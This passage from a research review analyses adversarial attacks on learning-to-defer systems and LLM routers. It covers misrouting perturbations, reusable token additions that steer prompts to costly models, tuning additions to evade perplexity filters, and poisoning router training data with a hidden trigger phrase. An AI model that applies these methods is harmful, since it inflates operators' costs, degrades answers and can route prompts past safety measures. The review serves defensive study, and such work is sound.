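
or about 17% of the queries. The same sum gives 9% for expert 1 and less than 1% for expert 2. These figures are much less reliable than the one for CIFAR-100, because a regional expert's error depends heavily on which houses it receives. An attacker may find it easiest to divert houses that lie inside the target's region or close to it, where the target's estimates are decent. Expert 2 could then be receiving many more queries than the error suggests. But capture was clearly far from complete, whichever agent the attacker chose.

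One likely reason is that a record in this data set has only eight features, compared with 3,072 for a photograph in CIFAR-100, so an attacker has far fewer small changes to add together. The budget may also be too small to hide where a house is. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual for such networks though the paper does not specify it, a budget of a quarter of the variance is a quarter of a standard deviation. For latitude, that is about half a degree, or 60 kilometres, so a house in Los Angeles would still appear to be in Southern California.

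This result suggests that the near-total capture on images will not carry over to every kind of data. But it comes from one table of housing data and one very small rejector, so it doesn't show that systems with few inputs are safe in general.

### Which attack does more harm?

The untargeted attack does less damage than some attacks that steer queries to a fixed target, even though it is supposed to find the worst outcome from any agent. On CIFAR-100, it leaves 17.2% of images correctly classified, while steering queries to expert 3 leaves 13.4%. On California Housing, it raises the error to 0.29, while steering queries to expert 1 or expert 3 raises it to 0.40 or 0.41.

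The paper gives the untargeted result on California as 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.3 over four runs. No other deviation in that table is above 0.05, so the 0.3 may be a misprint for 0.03. If the 0.3 is correct, the damage from the untargeted attack varied widely between runs, and the comparison with the targeted attacks means little. The CIFAR-100 comparison does not have this problem, because its deviations are 0.1 and 0.2 points.

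The untargeted attack can fall short because increasing a correct agent's lead can also raise the surrogate loss, as in the earlier linear example. Take a CIFAR-100 image that the main model and expert 1 classify correctly and the other two experts misclassify. The costs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the complementary costs are 2, 2, 1 and 1, totalling 6. If the attacker gives one agent's score a large lead $L$ over the others, the surrogate loss is roughly $L$ times the sum of the other agents' complementary costs. That is $5L$ if the leader is wrong and $4L$ if it is correct, so a large lead for a correct agent produces about four fifths of the loss that the same lead for a wrong one would. PGD follows the local slope, which may well point towards increasing a correct agent's lead if that agent is already ahead.

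On CIFAR-100, running the targeted attack once for each agent could leave at most 13.4% of the images correctly classified, since that includes the attack on expert 3. The figure would probably be far lower, because an image would count as correct only if none of the four attacks sent it to an agent that gets it wrong, and few images are classified correctly by all four agents.

Targeting the weakest agent does not always do the most damage either. In the California system, expert 2 has by far the largest error on its own, but steering queries to it raises the system's error only to 0.21. (Montreuil and colleagues describe expert 3 as the weaker one because its region is small, although it has the lowest error of the three in their own results.) An attacker needs an agent that performs badly and that queries can be steered to, and has to try the attack to find out which agents queries can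 be steered to.

Pascal VOC shows the opposite pattern. The untargeted attack lowers precision to 9.7, which is less than any agent scores alone. The system scores 17.4 when every picture goes to the animal expert and 20.4 when every picture goes to the vehicle expert.

This is possible because an attacker who doesn't need to send every picture to the same agent can pick a bad one for each. Imagine that half the pictures show animals and half show vehicles, and that each expert finds 40% of the objects in its own half and none in the other. Either expert alone would find 20% of all the objects, and a system with a good rejector would find 40%. If an attacker made the rejector send animals to the vehicle expert and vehicles to the animal expert, the system would find nothing. The real pictures also contain people and furniture, for which the attacker only has to keep the query away from the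 main model.

When the experts specialize in different areas, sending every image to one agent can't do as much damage as choosing a bad agent for each image, because even a poor specialist receives some images that suit it. An attack that chooses per image can therefore push the system's score below what it would get by always using its worst agent. On CIFAR-100, one agent is wrong on almost everything, so sending it every image has nearly the same effect as choosing a bad agent for each one.

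### Which version of the input do the agents receive?

Montreuil and colleagues hold the agents' answers fixed in their theory, but it is less clear whether they also did so in their tests. They write that their scripts are public, but the paper doesn't link to any code that would settle this.

The agents probably answered the original images while the rejector received the altered ones. When the attack steers every image to the main model on Pascal VOC, the system scores 39.5, exactly what the main model scores on clean images. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures are 61.1% and 61.0%. Neither main model has any defence, so the altered images would probably have lowered their scores. Changes that fool one network often fool another to some extent, and this effect tends to be strongest between networks of the same design, as the rejector and the main model are on CIFAR-100.

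The tests did not give the agents the altered image. This makes no difference for the simulated experts on CIFAR-100, because they answer from the image's true category and never process the image. But the other agents would usually receive the altered image in a real system, so a real attack could do more damage than these tests measured.

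## What changes when the predictor and the rejector are trained together?

In the two-stage tests, the attacks changed which agent answered a query but apparently did not change the agents' answers. A one-stage system learns to predict and allocate together, so one change to the input can alter the system's own answer, the choice of agent, or both. Montreuil and colleagues studied this case in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. Their untargeted attack cut the accuracy of undefended systems from 82.67% to 27.47% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.39% to 30.82% on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images. Much of this drop probably came from wrong labels rather than misrouting.

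### One list of labels and experts

A one-stage classifier with $K$ classes and $J$ experts uses a single network, $h$, to score all the labels and experts in one list. Each of the $K+J$ entries is an action, so a system with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and three experts has 13 actions. No separate component decides whether to defer, so raising the score for "dog" can change the decision from "cat" to "dog" on one image and from an expert to "dog" on another.

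The undefended classifiers use the method of *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023), which extends Mozannar and Sontag's loss from one expert to several. In the notation of *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025), slightly adapted, the deferral loss is

$$\ell_{\text{def}} = \mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\le K] + \sum_{k=1}^{J} c_k\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)=K+k]$$

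where $h(x)$ is the winning action, $y$ is the true label and $c_k$ is the cost of expert $k$. The first term charges 1 for a wrong label, and the second charges the cost of whichever expert receives the query. With cross-entropy, the surrogate is

$$\Phi_{\text{def}} = -\log q_y - \sum_{k=1}^{J} (1-c_k)\log q_{K+k}$$

where $q_j$ is now action $j$'s softmax share among all $K+J$ actions. The true label has a weight of 1, a right and cheap expert has a weight just below 1, and a wrong expert has a weight of about zero. Wrong labels have no term of their own.

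### The two attacks and the harm they do

As in the two-stage case, the untargeted attacker maximises the surrogate within the perturbation budget:

$$x'_{\text{untargeted}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\gamma} \Phi_{\text{def}}(h,x')$$

The targeted attacker picks an action $j_t$ and minimises the penalty for not choosing it:

$$x'_{\text{targeted}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\gamma} -\log q_{j_t}(x')$$

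In the two-stage version, the target is always an agent. With joint training, it can also be a class label, and the attack is then an ordinary targeted attack on a classifier.

Montreuil and colleagues describe three ways in which an untargeted attack does harm. It can cause a wrong prediction, block a useful deferral or cause a needless one. The fees in their CIFAR-10 system are 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 for the three experts, which gives costs like these:

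| Harm | Action before the attack | Action after the attack | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | Right label | Wrong label | 0 | 1 |
| Blocked deferral | Expert 1, who is right | Wrong label | 0.05 | 1 |
| Needless deferral | Right label | Expert 3, who is right | 0 | 0.1 |
| Needless deferral | Right label | Expert 3, who is wrong | 0 | 1.1 |

Needlessly deferring a query to an expert who answers correctly does not affect accuracy, but the operator still pays for it. An attacker who wanted only to run up fees could therefore succeed on every query without lowering the system's accuracy.

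An attacker who follows the slope of the surrogate can again move in the wrong direction. Suppose there are no fees, and that predicting the true label and deferring to one expert would both give the right answer. The slope of the surrogate with respect to the true label's score is then $2q_y-1$, which is positive once the label's share $q_y$ exceeds a half. An attacker who starts there can increase the surrogate by raising the true label's score and lowering the expert's, which leaves the system's answer unchanged. This may help explain why, on both image sets, the untargeted attack left more images correctly classified than the targeted attack did.

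### Regression: two functions and one altered input

*Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* points out that the single-list method does not work for regression, because a numerical target has no finite list of labels to score. A one-stage regression system instead uses a common loss to train a predictor $f$, which outputs a number, and a rejector $r$, which scores the predictor and the $J$ experts. When an attacker alters an input, both functions receive the altered version.

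With the predictor as agent 0, the attacker maximises

$$\Phi_{\text{def}}(r,f,x') = -\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j(x')\log q_j(x') - (J-1)\,c_0(x')$$

where $c_0(x')$ is the predictor's error at the altered input, plus its fee if it has one. In a two-stage attack the complementary costs $\tau_j$ stay fixed while the attacker searches. Here every expert's complementary cost includes $c_0(x')$, so these weights change with the input. The experts' answers are still fixed.

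Collecting the terms that contain $c_0(x')$ gives it a total coefficient of

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log q_j(x') - (J-1)$$

The experts' shares add up to less than 1, so the sum of their penalties is more than $J\log J$, which is at least $J-1$. The coefficient is therefore positive, and a larger predictor error always increases the surrogate, even on inputs that the rejector sends to an expert. An attacker who maximises the surrogate may use part of the budget to worsen a prediction that the system doesn't use.

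An attacker can easily distort the prediction in the two regression systems that Montreuil and colleagues tested, because the predictor in each is a single linear layer. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\gamma$ can shift the prediction by up to $\gamma$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Whether a targeted attack succeeds depends only on the rejector's scores. But if the attack sends the query to the predictor, the predictor answers from the altered input, so the result can be worse than if the predictor had answered the original input without any experts.

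### The four experiments

For CIFAR-10, Montreuil and colleagues trained a very small network as the system's own model and three larger networks as experts, each on part of the data. Over all the images, the experts are right only 37.55%, 35.92% and 38.54% of the time. The DermaMNIST experts are simulated. Each is assigned three of the seven classes, with some overlap between experts. It is right 85% of the time on those classes and guesses on the rest. The experts' overall accuracies are 28.48%, 30.52% and 71.72%. Expert 3's classes must cover about 81% of the images to give it such a high accuracy, so sending every image to this expert would do fairly little damage.

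The first regression task, Communities and Crime, is to predict crime rates in American communities from social and economic data. The system has three experts that specialise in areas such as demographics and housing. The second task, COIL 2000, uses an insurance company's customer records and has four experts. The table gives the results for the undefended systems, as accuracy for the image tasks and root-mean-square error for the regression tasks.

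| Data set | Actions | Budget | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 labels, 3 experts | 8/255 | 82.67% | 27.47% | 19.80% |
| DermaMNIST | 7 labels, 3 experts | 8/255 | 83.39% | 30.82% | 27.08% |
| Communities and Crime | Predictor, 3 experts | 0.5 | 9.96 | 18.08 | 56.74 |
| COIL 2000 | Predictor, 4 experts | 2 | 7.02 | 11.61 | 8.31 |

The regression errors seem to be multiplied by 100. On Communities and Crime, the paper lists the experts' errors as 0.54, 1.14 and 1.56, so a system with a true error of 9.96 would be far worse than any of its experts.

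All the attacks use PGD, but the paper gives neither the number of steps nor the norm. The missing norm matters most for the regression tasks. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 and the budget applies to each feature separately, a budget of 2 lets the attacker shift every feature in a customer's record by two standard deviations, so the record would no longer describe the same customer. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, it is far stricter. On the image tasks, a strong attack with this budget would normally bring an undefended classifier's accuracy close to zero, so the attacks were probably weaker than they could have been.

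### Wrong labels or wrong agents?

The paper does not report how often the systems deferred, before or during the attacks, but the fees offer a way to estimate it. Alongside the accuracies, the paper gives a deferral loss under attack of 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 69.60, presumably a percentage, on DermaMNIST. This is probably the ordinary deferral loss on inputs under the untargeted attack, which is the error rate plus the average fee, because it is slightly above the error under that attack in all four experiments. Montreuil and colleagues describe it as a worst-case loss that covers every outcome within the attacker's reach, but it can't be, because the targeted attack alone makes the CIFAR-10 system wrong on 80.2% of the images, and a worst-case loss could not be lower than 0.80.

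If so, the average fee on DermaMNIST is

$$0.6960 - (1-0.3082) = 0.0042$$

Each deferral costs at least 0.05, so the system can have deferred on at most about 8% of the attacked images. It got 69% of the attacked images wrong, so it must have mislabeled at least 61% itself, without deferring to an expert. Needless deferrals can therefore account for only a small part of the damage. Some of the system's own wrong labels may have replaced useful deferrals, but nobody can tell how many without knowing the deferral rate before the attack.

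The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives an average fee of about 0.025. With fees between 0.05 and 0.1, and allowing for rounding in the published loss, the system deferred on between a fifth and three fifths of the attacked images. Misrouting could therefore have played a larger part on CIFAR-10, but the range is too wide to show how large a part.

### What does the targeted attack measure?

The figures for the targeted attack don't directly measure how easily an attacker can steer queries. Montreuil and colleagues drew the target at random from all the actions, and on CIFAR-10, 10 of the 13 actions are class labels. If every action was equally likely, about 77% of the attacks tried to force a label and 23% a deferral.

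It is possible to work out what accuracy such a mixture would produce if every attack succeeded. For any image exactly one of the ten labels is right, and each expert is right at its own rate, so the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{100\% + 37.55\% + 35.92\% + 38.54\%}{13} \approx 16.3\%$$

The measured accuracy of 19.80% is consistent with about 95% of the attacks succeeding and the rest leaving the system at its usual accuracy. If the draw excluded the true label, accuracy would be 9.3% when every attack succeeded, and the measured figure would correspond to a success rate of about 86%. Both estimates assume that the experts' answers did not change.

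Forced labels also do more damage than forced deferrals here. On CIFAR-10, a random label is right 10% of the time and a random expert 37%. If an attack always succeeded and forced each of the 13 actions equally often, accuracy would fall by 66 points, 56 of them from forced labels. On DermaMNIST, where seven of the ten actions are labels, it would fall by 60 points, 48 of them from forced labels. An attack that always forced deferral to a random expert would leave accuracy at about 37% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on DermaMNIST, well above the published results for the targeted attack.

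The draw may not have been uniform, and the inputs may not even have had separate targets. The October 2025 version of the paper describes the target as "attack-9 chosen at random", which might mean that one action was the target for the whole test. If that was action 9, which would be a class label on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 figure would include no forced deferrals. On DermaMNIST, the targeted result of 27.08% is close to what a uniform draw would give, but it is also within 1.5 percentage points of expert 1's accuracy. Sending every image to expert 1 would have produced nearly the same result as an attack that mostly forced labels.

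The regression results should be more informative about deferral, since every action except one is an expert. On Communities and Crime, if the targets were drawn uniformly and every attack succeeded, the error would rise to at least 100 on the paper's scale. The measured error was 56.74, while expert 1's own error is 54.42. Perhaps nearly all the queries went to expert 1, or perhaps the targets varied and only about a third of the attacks worked. In either case, the targeted attack raised the error by nearly six times as much as the untargeted one, so the budget allowed much worse outcomes than the untargeted attack produced.

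For COIL 2000, the paper lists the experts' errors as 0.0744, 0.0747, 0.0741 and 0.831. The system's error under the targeted attack was 8.31, the same digits as expert 4's. If the paper dropped a zero and expert 4's error is really 0.0831, the attack sent all or nearly all queries to that expert. If 0.831 is correct, sending even 0.3% of the queries to expert 4 would be enough to explain the result. A misprint seems much more likely. In that case, the untargeted error of 11.61 is well above every expert's error, and part of the damage probably came from the predictor's response to the altered input.

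A better test of misrouting would report forced labels and forced deferrals separately. For each expert, it would give the share of queries that the attack diverted to that expert, along with the resulting accuracy and fees. The two-stage study by Montreuil and colleagues reports the accuracy for each target, so readers can estimate its capture rates. For an untargeted attack on a classifier, a table of actions before and after the attack would show how often each of the three harms occurred. Regression needs two extra runs. Giving the altered input only to the rejector would measure the damage from misrouting, and giving it only to the predictor would measure the damage from bad predictions.

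## Do such attacks work against systems that route queries among language models?

They do, often without access to the router's parameters. Many services use a cheap language model for easy prompts and an expensive one for hard prompts, and a router decides which one answers. Since January 2025, several research teams have shown that adding a few words to a prompt can make a router choose the wrong model. Some of them attacked commercial products, which nobody has done with the deferral systems in the previous two sections.

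### How a router decides

A typical router gives each prompt $x$ a score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$R(x) = \begin{cases} \text{strong model} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{weak model} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score usually estimates how likely people are to prefer the answer from the strong model, which is the expensive one. Much of the training data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

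This router is a rejector with two agents. If we treat $S(x)$ as the strong model's score and the threshold $\tau$ as the weak model's constant score, the prompt goes to the model with the higher score, as before. The system is also two-stage, since both models exist before anyone trains the router. Raising the threshold has the same effect as raising the consultation cost of the strong model. If the weak model gets 30% of similar prompts wrong and the strong model 10%, the strong model is worth consulting at any consultation cost below 0.2.

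However, operators often set the threshold by quota, scoring a sample of prompts and choosing the $\tau$ that sends, say, half of them to the strong model. The quota holds only while later prompts resemble the sample. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) set thresholds on Chatbot Arena prompts and then tried exam questions and school maths problems. About 98% of these went to the strong model, with no attacker involved.

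With two agents and one score, an attacker can only push the score up or down. Most of the research is about pushing it up.

### What replaces the perturbation budget?

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but a prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by tiny amounts. The attacker has to replace tokens or add new ones, so a norm with a limit $\gamma$ no longer describes the changes they are allowed to make.

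Researchers instead keep the added text short and require the model to answer the original question as well as before. The added text can be noticeable, because in most of these systems no person reads the prompt before a model answers it. PGD doesn't apply directly, since a small step along the gradient rarely ends on an actual token. An attacker can try replacement tokens and keep those that move the score in the desired direction.

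### One addition for every prompt

The attacker in Shafran and colleagues' study controls some or all of the text that an application passes to its router. The attacker wants the strong model to answer, either to get better answers than they are paying for or to raise the operator's bill.

The attack is a short sequence of tokens that the attacker puts in front of any prompt. To find one, the researchers start with ten identical tokens and repeatedly try replacing one with a random token, keeping the change if it raises the router's score. They run this search without a prompt, so an attacker only has to do it once and doesn't need to know the threshold or which prompts would have gone to the weak model. The search takes about half an hour or less on one graphics card. Attaching a prompt often lowers the sequence's score, but the search reaches such a high score that the sequence and prompt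 together usually still score above the prompt alone.

Shafran and colleagues tested four open-source routers from a project called RouteLLM:

- The similarity router compares a prompt with past prompts and gives more weight to the votes on similar ones.
- The matrix-factorisation router learns a numerical profile of each model and matches it with the prompt.
- The BERT router is a small language model trained to predict which answer people would prefer.
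- The LLM router is a larger language model, with 8 billion parameters, trained to rate how hard a prompt is.

They set each threshold to send about half the prompts to the strong model. The test prompts were 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 maths problems from GSM8K. The table shows the range of results across these three benchmarks. The first two columns of figures give the share of weak-model prompts that moved to the strong model. The last column gives the share of strong-model prompts that moved to the weak model when the researchers ran the search in reverse.

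| Router | Optimised addition | Ten random tokens | Optimised in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 90–100% | 49–97% | 9–48% |
| Matrix factorisation | 78–100% | 6–34% | 67–78% |
| BERT | 100% | 14–62% | 29–80% |
| LLM | 73–95% | 38–68% | 1–5% |

These are white-box results, but the search uses only the router's scores, not its gradients, so anyone who can see the scores could run it. The optimised additions moved no prompts in the opposite direction to the one intended. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about detecting such attacks, tests existing attack methods on the same four routers. Against the LLM router, these methods diverted all the prompts on nearly every benchmark.

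Adding ten random tokens diverted nearly all of the MT-Bench prompts that the similarity router would otherwise have sent to the weak model. This is surprising because random noise hardly affects a classifier's scores for an image. These routers are therefore brittle even when nobody has optimised the input.

Telling the router that a prompt was difficult mostly failed. With the matrix-factorisation router, such instructions moved no prompts to the strong model, and every maths problem that would have gone to the strong model went to the weak one instead. A trained scorer doesn't follow instructions but scores them as part of the prompt. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), however, describes direct instructions to the router as a very real problem. Both may be right, because some operators use a general-purpose language model as the router, and such a model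 does follow instructions.

Pushing prompts towards the weak model was harder. With the LLM router, the reversed search moved almost no prompts to the weak model and moved 21% to 55% of the weak-model prompts to the strong one, the opposite of its aim. Perhaps added gibberish tends to make a prompt look difficult, whatever the attacker intends. In the deferral experiments, the attacks did damage by sending queries to worse agents. The reversed search is the closest equivalent here, and its results are much less consistent.

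### What happens to the answers?

An attack that diverts prompts to a better model can improve the answers, so accuracy doesn't measure the damage here as it did for the deferral systems. In Shafran and colleagues' white-box tests, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 44–50%, depending on the router, to 63–67%. It barely changed on the multiple-choice questions, since the two models are about equally good at them. With GPT-4 as the strong model, maths accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90%.

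Some of the gain in the first comparison is hard to explain. The paper gives the strong model's accuracy on the maths benchmark as 57%, so sending it every problem should not produce 63% or more. The excess may be due to chance, since the sample had only 100 problems.

The added tokens seldom disrupted the models' answers. Occasionally a model's output described part of the prompt as a jumble of characters but still answered the question. The attack raises the operator's bill, but an operator who monitored only the quality of answers would see no sign of it and might even see an improvement.

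### Attacks without access to the router

To test a black-box attack, Shafran and colleagues optimised additions on one open-source router and used them on the others without querying those routers beforehand. This diverted an average of 70% of the weak-model prompts, compared with 94% in the white-box tests. Lengthening the addition from 10 tokens to 50 raised the black-box figure to 84%.

The rate varied widely around the average, ranging from 16% to 82% on the multiple-choice questions depending on the pair of routers. The paper describes the LLM router as the hardest to attack this way, but on these questions additions from the other three routers diverted 74% to 81% of the prompts it would otherwise have sent to the weak model. The matrix-factorisation router was more resistant to additions from two of the other three routers, which diverted 16% and 20% of such prompts. No router in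 the set resisted the attack on every benchmark.

Transfer between these four routers is also an easy case. The same team trained all of them on the same human votes, so they probably learned to rate similar prompts as difficult. An attacker can't count on having such a close substitute for a commercial router, whose training data may be private.

The commercial tests are more informative for that reason. In late 2024, the researchers took the 40 additions they had made for the open-source routers and tested them on products from three companies, using the MT-Bench questions.

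Unify's router was highly vulnerable. The researchers configured it to send 49% of the unaltered prompts to GPT-4o and the rest to Mixtral 8x7B, a cheaper open-weight model. The additions diverted between 79% and 91% of the Mixtral prompts to GPT-4o, depending on which open-source router the additions came from, and moved no prompts from GPT-4o to Mixtral.

OpenRouter's system chose among three models and normally sent 96% of the prompts to the cheapest, Llama 3 70B. Nine of the 40 additions made it send every prompt to GPT-4o, and the other 31 had no effect. Shafran and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Nine is still enough for an attacker, who can try the additions one by one and keep any that works, as long as the price or some other clue reveals which model answered.

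NotDiamond's router was the most resistant. It sent 82% of the unaltered prompts to GPT-4o, and the additions diverted only 15% to 21% of the other 13 or so, typically two or three prompts. A few prompts also moved the other way, so GPT-4o's share rose only to about 84%. The researchers then made o1-mini the strong model, and the router split the prompts more evenly, 54% to 46%. The additions moved 13% to 16% of the weak-model prompts to o1-mini and 3% to 6% of the o1-mini prompts to the weak model, raising o1-mini's share by about four percentage points.

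This evidence does not show that NotDiamond's router is secure, because the researchers tested it with additions made for other routers and tuned none to this one. NotDiamond also offered a free tool that showed which model its router would choose for a given prompt. An attacker could use such a tool to test thousands of candidate additions. All three products may have changed since 2024.

### Can a filter catch the added text?

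Since the added tokens are gibberish, an obvious defence is to reject prompts that don't look like natural language. Shafran and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a piece of text. They calculated it with GPT-2, an old model small enough to run on every prompt. With the similarity router and the maths problems, one cut-off caught 97% of altered prompts and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

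They then changed the search so that the attacker also cares about perplexity. The new search looks for the addition $c$ that maximises

$$S(c \,\|\, x) - \alpha\,\big|\mathrm{PPL}(c) - \rho\big|$$

where $c \,\|\, x$ is the addition followed by the prompt (which is again left empty for a reusable addition), $\mathrm{PPL}(c)$ is the addition's perplexity, $\rho$ is the average perplexity of normal prompts and $\alpha$ sets how much the attacker cares about the difference. The aim is an addition of ordinary perplexity. Text with unusually low perplexity would stand out too.

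In the example given, the cut-off that had caught 97% of the altered prompts now caught none. A more general test measures how often an altered prompt has higher perplexity than a normal one, with 50% being no better than guessing. The rate was 66% to 71% on the maths problems and 50% to 55% on the other two benchmarks.

Changing an attack to evade a perplexity filter sometimes makes it much less effective, although Shafran and colleagues consider the effect insignificant. In their results for the multiple-choice questions, the share of weak-model prompts diverted fell from 100% to 66% for the BERT router and from 90% to 59% for the similarity router. For the matrix-factorisation router, the share fell by at most four points on any benchmark. Most of the prompts that the original attacks diverted were still diverted.

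The paper also discusses, but does not test, using a second language model to spot or rephrase unnatural prompts. Either defense would add a model call to every prompt, which could use up the savings that justify having a router.

### Ordinary wording and poisoned votes

The text added to a query can be readable. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected prompts that several routers scored highly and used GPT-4o to identify their common features. Many of the prompts began with formal phrases that introduce a task. The researchers put similar phrases in front of simple questions and tested three of the RouteLLM routers. They also ran a white-box attack on the LLM router and a third attack that corrupted the training data.

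| Router | White-box addition | Ordinary wording | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | not tested | 30.2% | 0–1.3% |
| Matrix factorisation | not tested | 37.4% | 85.9% |
| LLM | 76.5% | 68.8% | 97.9% |

The first two columns overstate the damage because Lin and colleagues count every simple question that goes to the strong model after the change, including any that would have gone there anyway. The average change in the score is more informative. The ordinary wording raised the estimated chance that people would prefer the strong model by 15 percentage points with the similarity router, 24 with matrix factorisation and 40 with the LLM router. These are substantial increases for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, and a perplexity filter would probably let such openings through because they read like normal text.

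In the poisoning attack, the attacker adds a meaningless three-word phrase to some simple prompts in the router's training data and records the strong model as the winner for each. The router learns to associate the phrase with a win for the strong model, so anyone who later includes it in a simple question gets that model. On prompts without the phrase, accuracy fell by 4.8% for the LLM router and only 0.2% for the matrix-factorisation router, so routine testing might well miss the change.

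The similarity router was almost immune, even when the phrase was 25 tokens long. It has no trained parameters that could link the phrase to the strong model. For each new prompt, it looks up votes on similar prompts, and a few odd words don't change which prompts are similar.

Lin and colleagues conclude that routers without training are the most robust at every stage, which the evidence supports for poisoning but not for altered prompts. Shafran and colleagues attacked the same type of router and diverted at least 90% of weak-model prompts, and ten random tokens were often enough. One likely reason is that the router's scores lie very close together. Zhang and colleagues report median scores between 0.220 and 0.229 for four very different sets of prompts. If the threshold sits in the middle of that range, a tiny increase in score takes a prompt across it.

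Lin and colleagues altered a stored data set rather than casting votes on a live website, so they did not test whether an attacker could poison the data in practice. Their paper describes the poisoned share as a tenth of the simple prompts in one place and a tenth of the whole data set in another. RouteLLM's Chatbot Arena data contain about 55,000 prompts, so in the second case an attacker might need about 5,500 votes. The models on the site are also anonymous, so the attacker would have to work out which answer came from the strong model.

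Research on the site's rankings suggests that attackers can overcome these obstacles. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), earlier studies found that an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote an answer, and that a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million can change the top of the rankings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that people can raise a model's rank by voting strategically in contests between its competitors. However, changing a close ranking is easier than planting a hidden phrase, and these studies did not test how few poisoned votes an attack on a router would need. Strategic voting could also affect the similarity router, which turns votes into scores with the same statistical method as the rankings.

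A router may be vulnerable even if its operator avoids public votes. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* notes that some routers learn from the results of their own past decisions, so an attacker who submits enough queries might bias the next round of training. The paper reports no experiment on how many queries this would take.

### Cascades

In a cascade of language models, a weak model answers first, a decision module checks whether the answer is good enough, and the system passes the prompt to a stronger model if it isn't. A router uses only the prompt, whereas the decision module can also use the answer. A cascade might seem safer, because a bad answer can show that the weak model failed on the prompt.

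Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked cascades by adding text to the end of the prompt. They argue that attacking one component is often not enough, because if the added text only makes the weak model answer wrongly, the decision module may detect the error and call the stronger model. Their added text therefore has one part aimed at the weak model and another aimed at the decision module, and the search improves the two parts in turn. As in a one-stage deferral system, a single change to the input affects both the answer and the decision whether to defer.

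Across nine data sets and 33 cascades, the attacks reduced accuracy by up to 84.6% and raised token use by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. These are the worst results from a large set of tests, so a typical cascade presumably fares better. The attacker's aims also conflict to some extent. To lower accuracy, an attacker wants the cascade to stop early with a wrong answer, which uses few tokens and little time. To raise token use and running time, they want it to call the stronger model, which will often get the answer right. Sun and colleagues report that one addition can do both kinds of harm at once, but the largest figures each come from an attack with a single aim.

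### How much of this applies to deferral systems?

Routers are now part of widely used products, but published measurements of attacks on them are scarce. OpenAI built a router into GPT-5, and Zhang and colleagues cite a news report that users could steer it to a cheaper model with a short, ordinary phrase, but the report is anecdotal and gives no success rate. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found that prompts that reach a weaker model are also more likely to get past safety measures.

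Montreuil and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the rejector, which left open whether an outsider could succeed without it. The results for Unify and OpenRouter show that an outsider sometimes can, using additions prepared on a public substitute. A hospital's rejector would be harder to imitate, because its training data would include patients' records and the past answers of its own specialists. To build a substitute, an outsider would have to find similar data or learn from the system's responses to many queries.

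Nearly all the router experiments involve two models, and pushing one score past a threshold is simpler than making a particular agent beat several others. Among the commercial systems tested, only OpenRouter's used three models. The additions moved prompts to GPT-4o and never to the third model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers hadn't designed them to send prompts to Claude. No one has tested whether an attacker could pick any one of ten language models, as the targeted attack on a rejector is supposed to do.

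None of these systems defers to people either, which could matter a lot with text because a person may notice the attack. A radiologist is unlikely to notice that a few thousand pixels have changed by 3%, but a human adviser who receives a customer's question with ten meaningless tokens in front of it will probably wonder why they are there, and can tell the operator. Additions in ordinary wording, like those of Lin and colleagues, would be much less likely to make anyone suspicious.

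## Who could profit from misrouting, and what would it cost the operator?

An expert who earns a fee for each query could profit from misrouting, and so could a customer who pays a flat fee and wants better answers. A saboteur might only want to raise the operator's costs or overload its human experts. There appears to be no documented case of such an attack on a deferral system or a language-model router. Estimates of the damage must therefore combine diversion rates from experiments with assumed prices and workloads, and most of the evidence about motives comes from other fields.

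### Running up the bill

If an attacker diverts queries from a cheap agent to an expensive one, the operator loses the difference in price on each of them:

$$\text{added cost} = N \cdot a \cdot w \cdot d \cdot (p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}})$$

Here $N$ is the number of queries, $a$ is the share the attacker alters, $w$ is the share of altered queries that would have gone to the cheap agent, and $d$ is the share of those queries that the attack diverts. The last factor is the price gap.

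Suppose a service handles a million prompts a day. Its expensive model costs 1 cent per prompt and its cheap one 0.1 cents, and the router normally sends half of the prompts to each, for a daily bill of $5,500. An attacker alters a tenth of the prompts and diverts 80% of those bound for the cheap model to the expensive one. That rate is between the averages that Shafran and colleagues measured for attacks with and without access to the router. The attack moves 40,000 prompts and adds $360 to the bill, or 6.5%. Altering every prompt would add $3,600.

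An attacker can raise the bill no higher than the cost of sending every prompt to the expensive model, which in this example is $10,000 a day, or 1.8 times the normal bill. Half the prompts already go to that model, so the attacker could at most double the bill even if the cheap model were free. Zhang and colleagues came close to that case in their experiments, because they paid for each call to GPT-4o but ran the weak model on their own machines. The possible increase is proportionally larger for a router that saves more money. If only 4% of prompts normally go to the expensive model, the daily bill is $1,360, and diverting everything raises it more than sevenfold.

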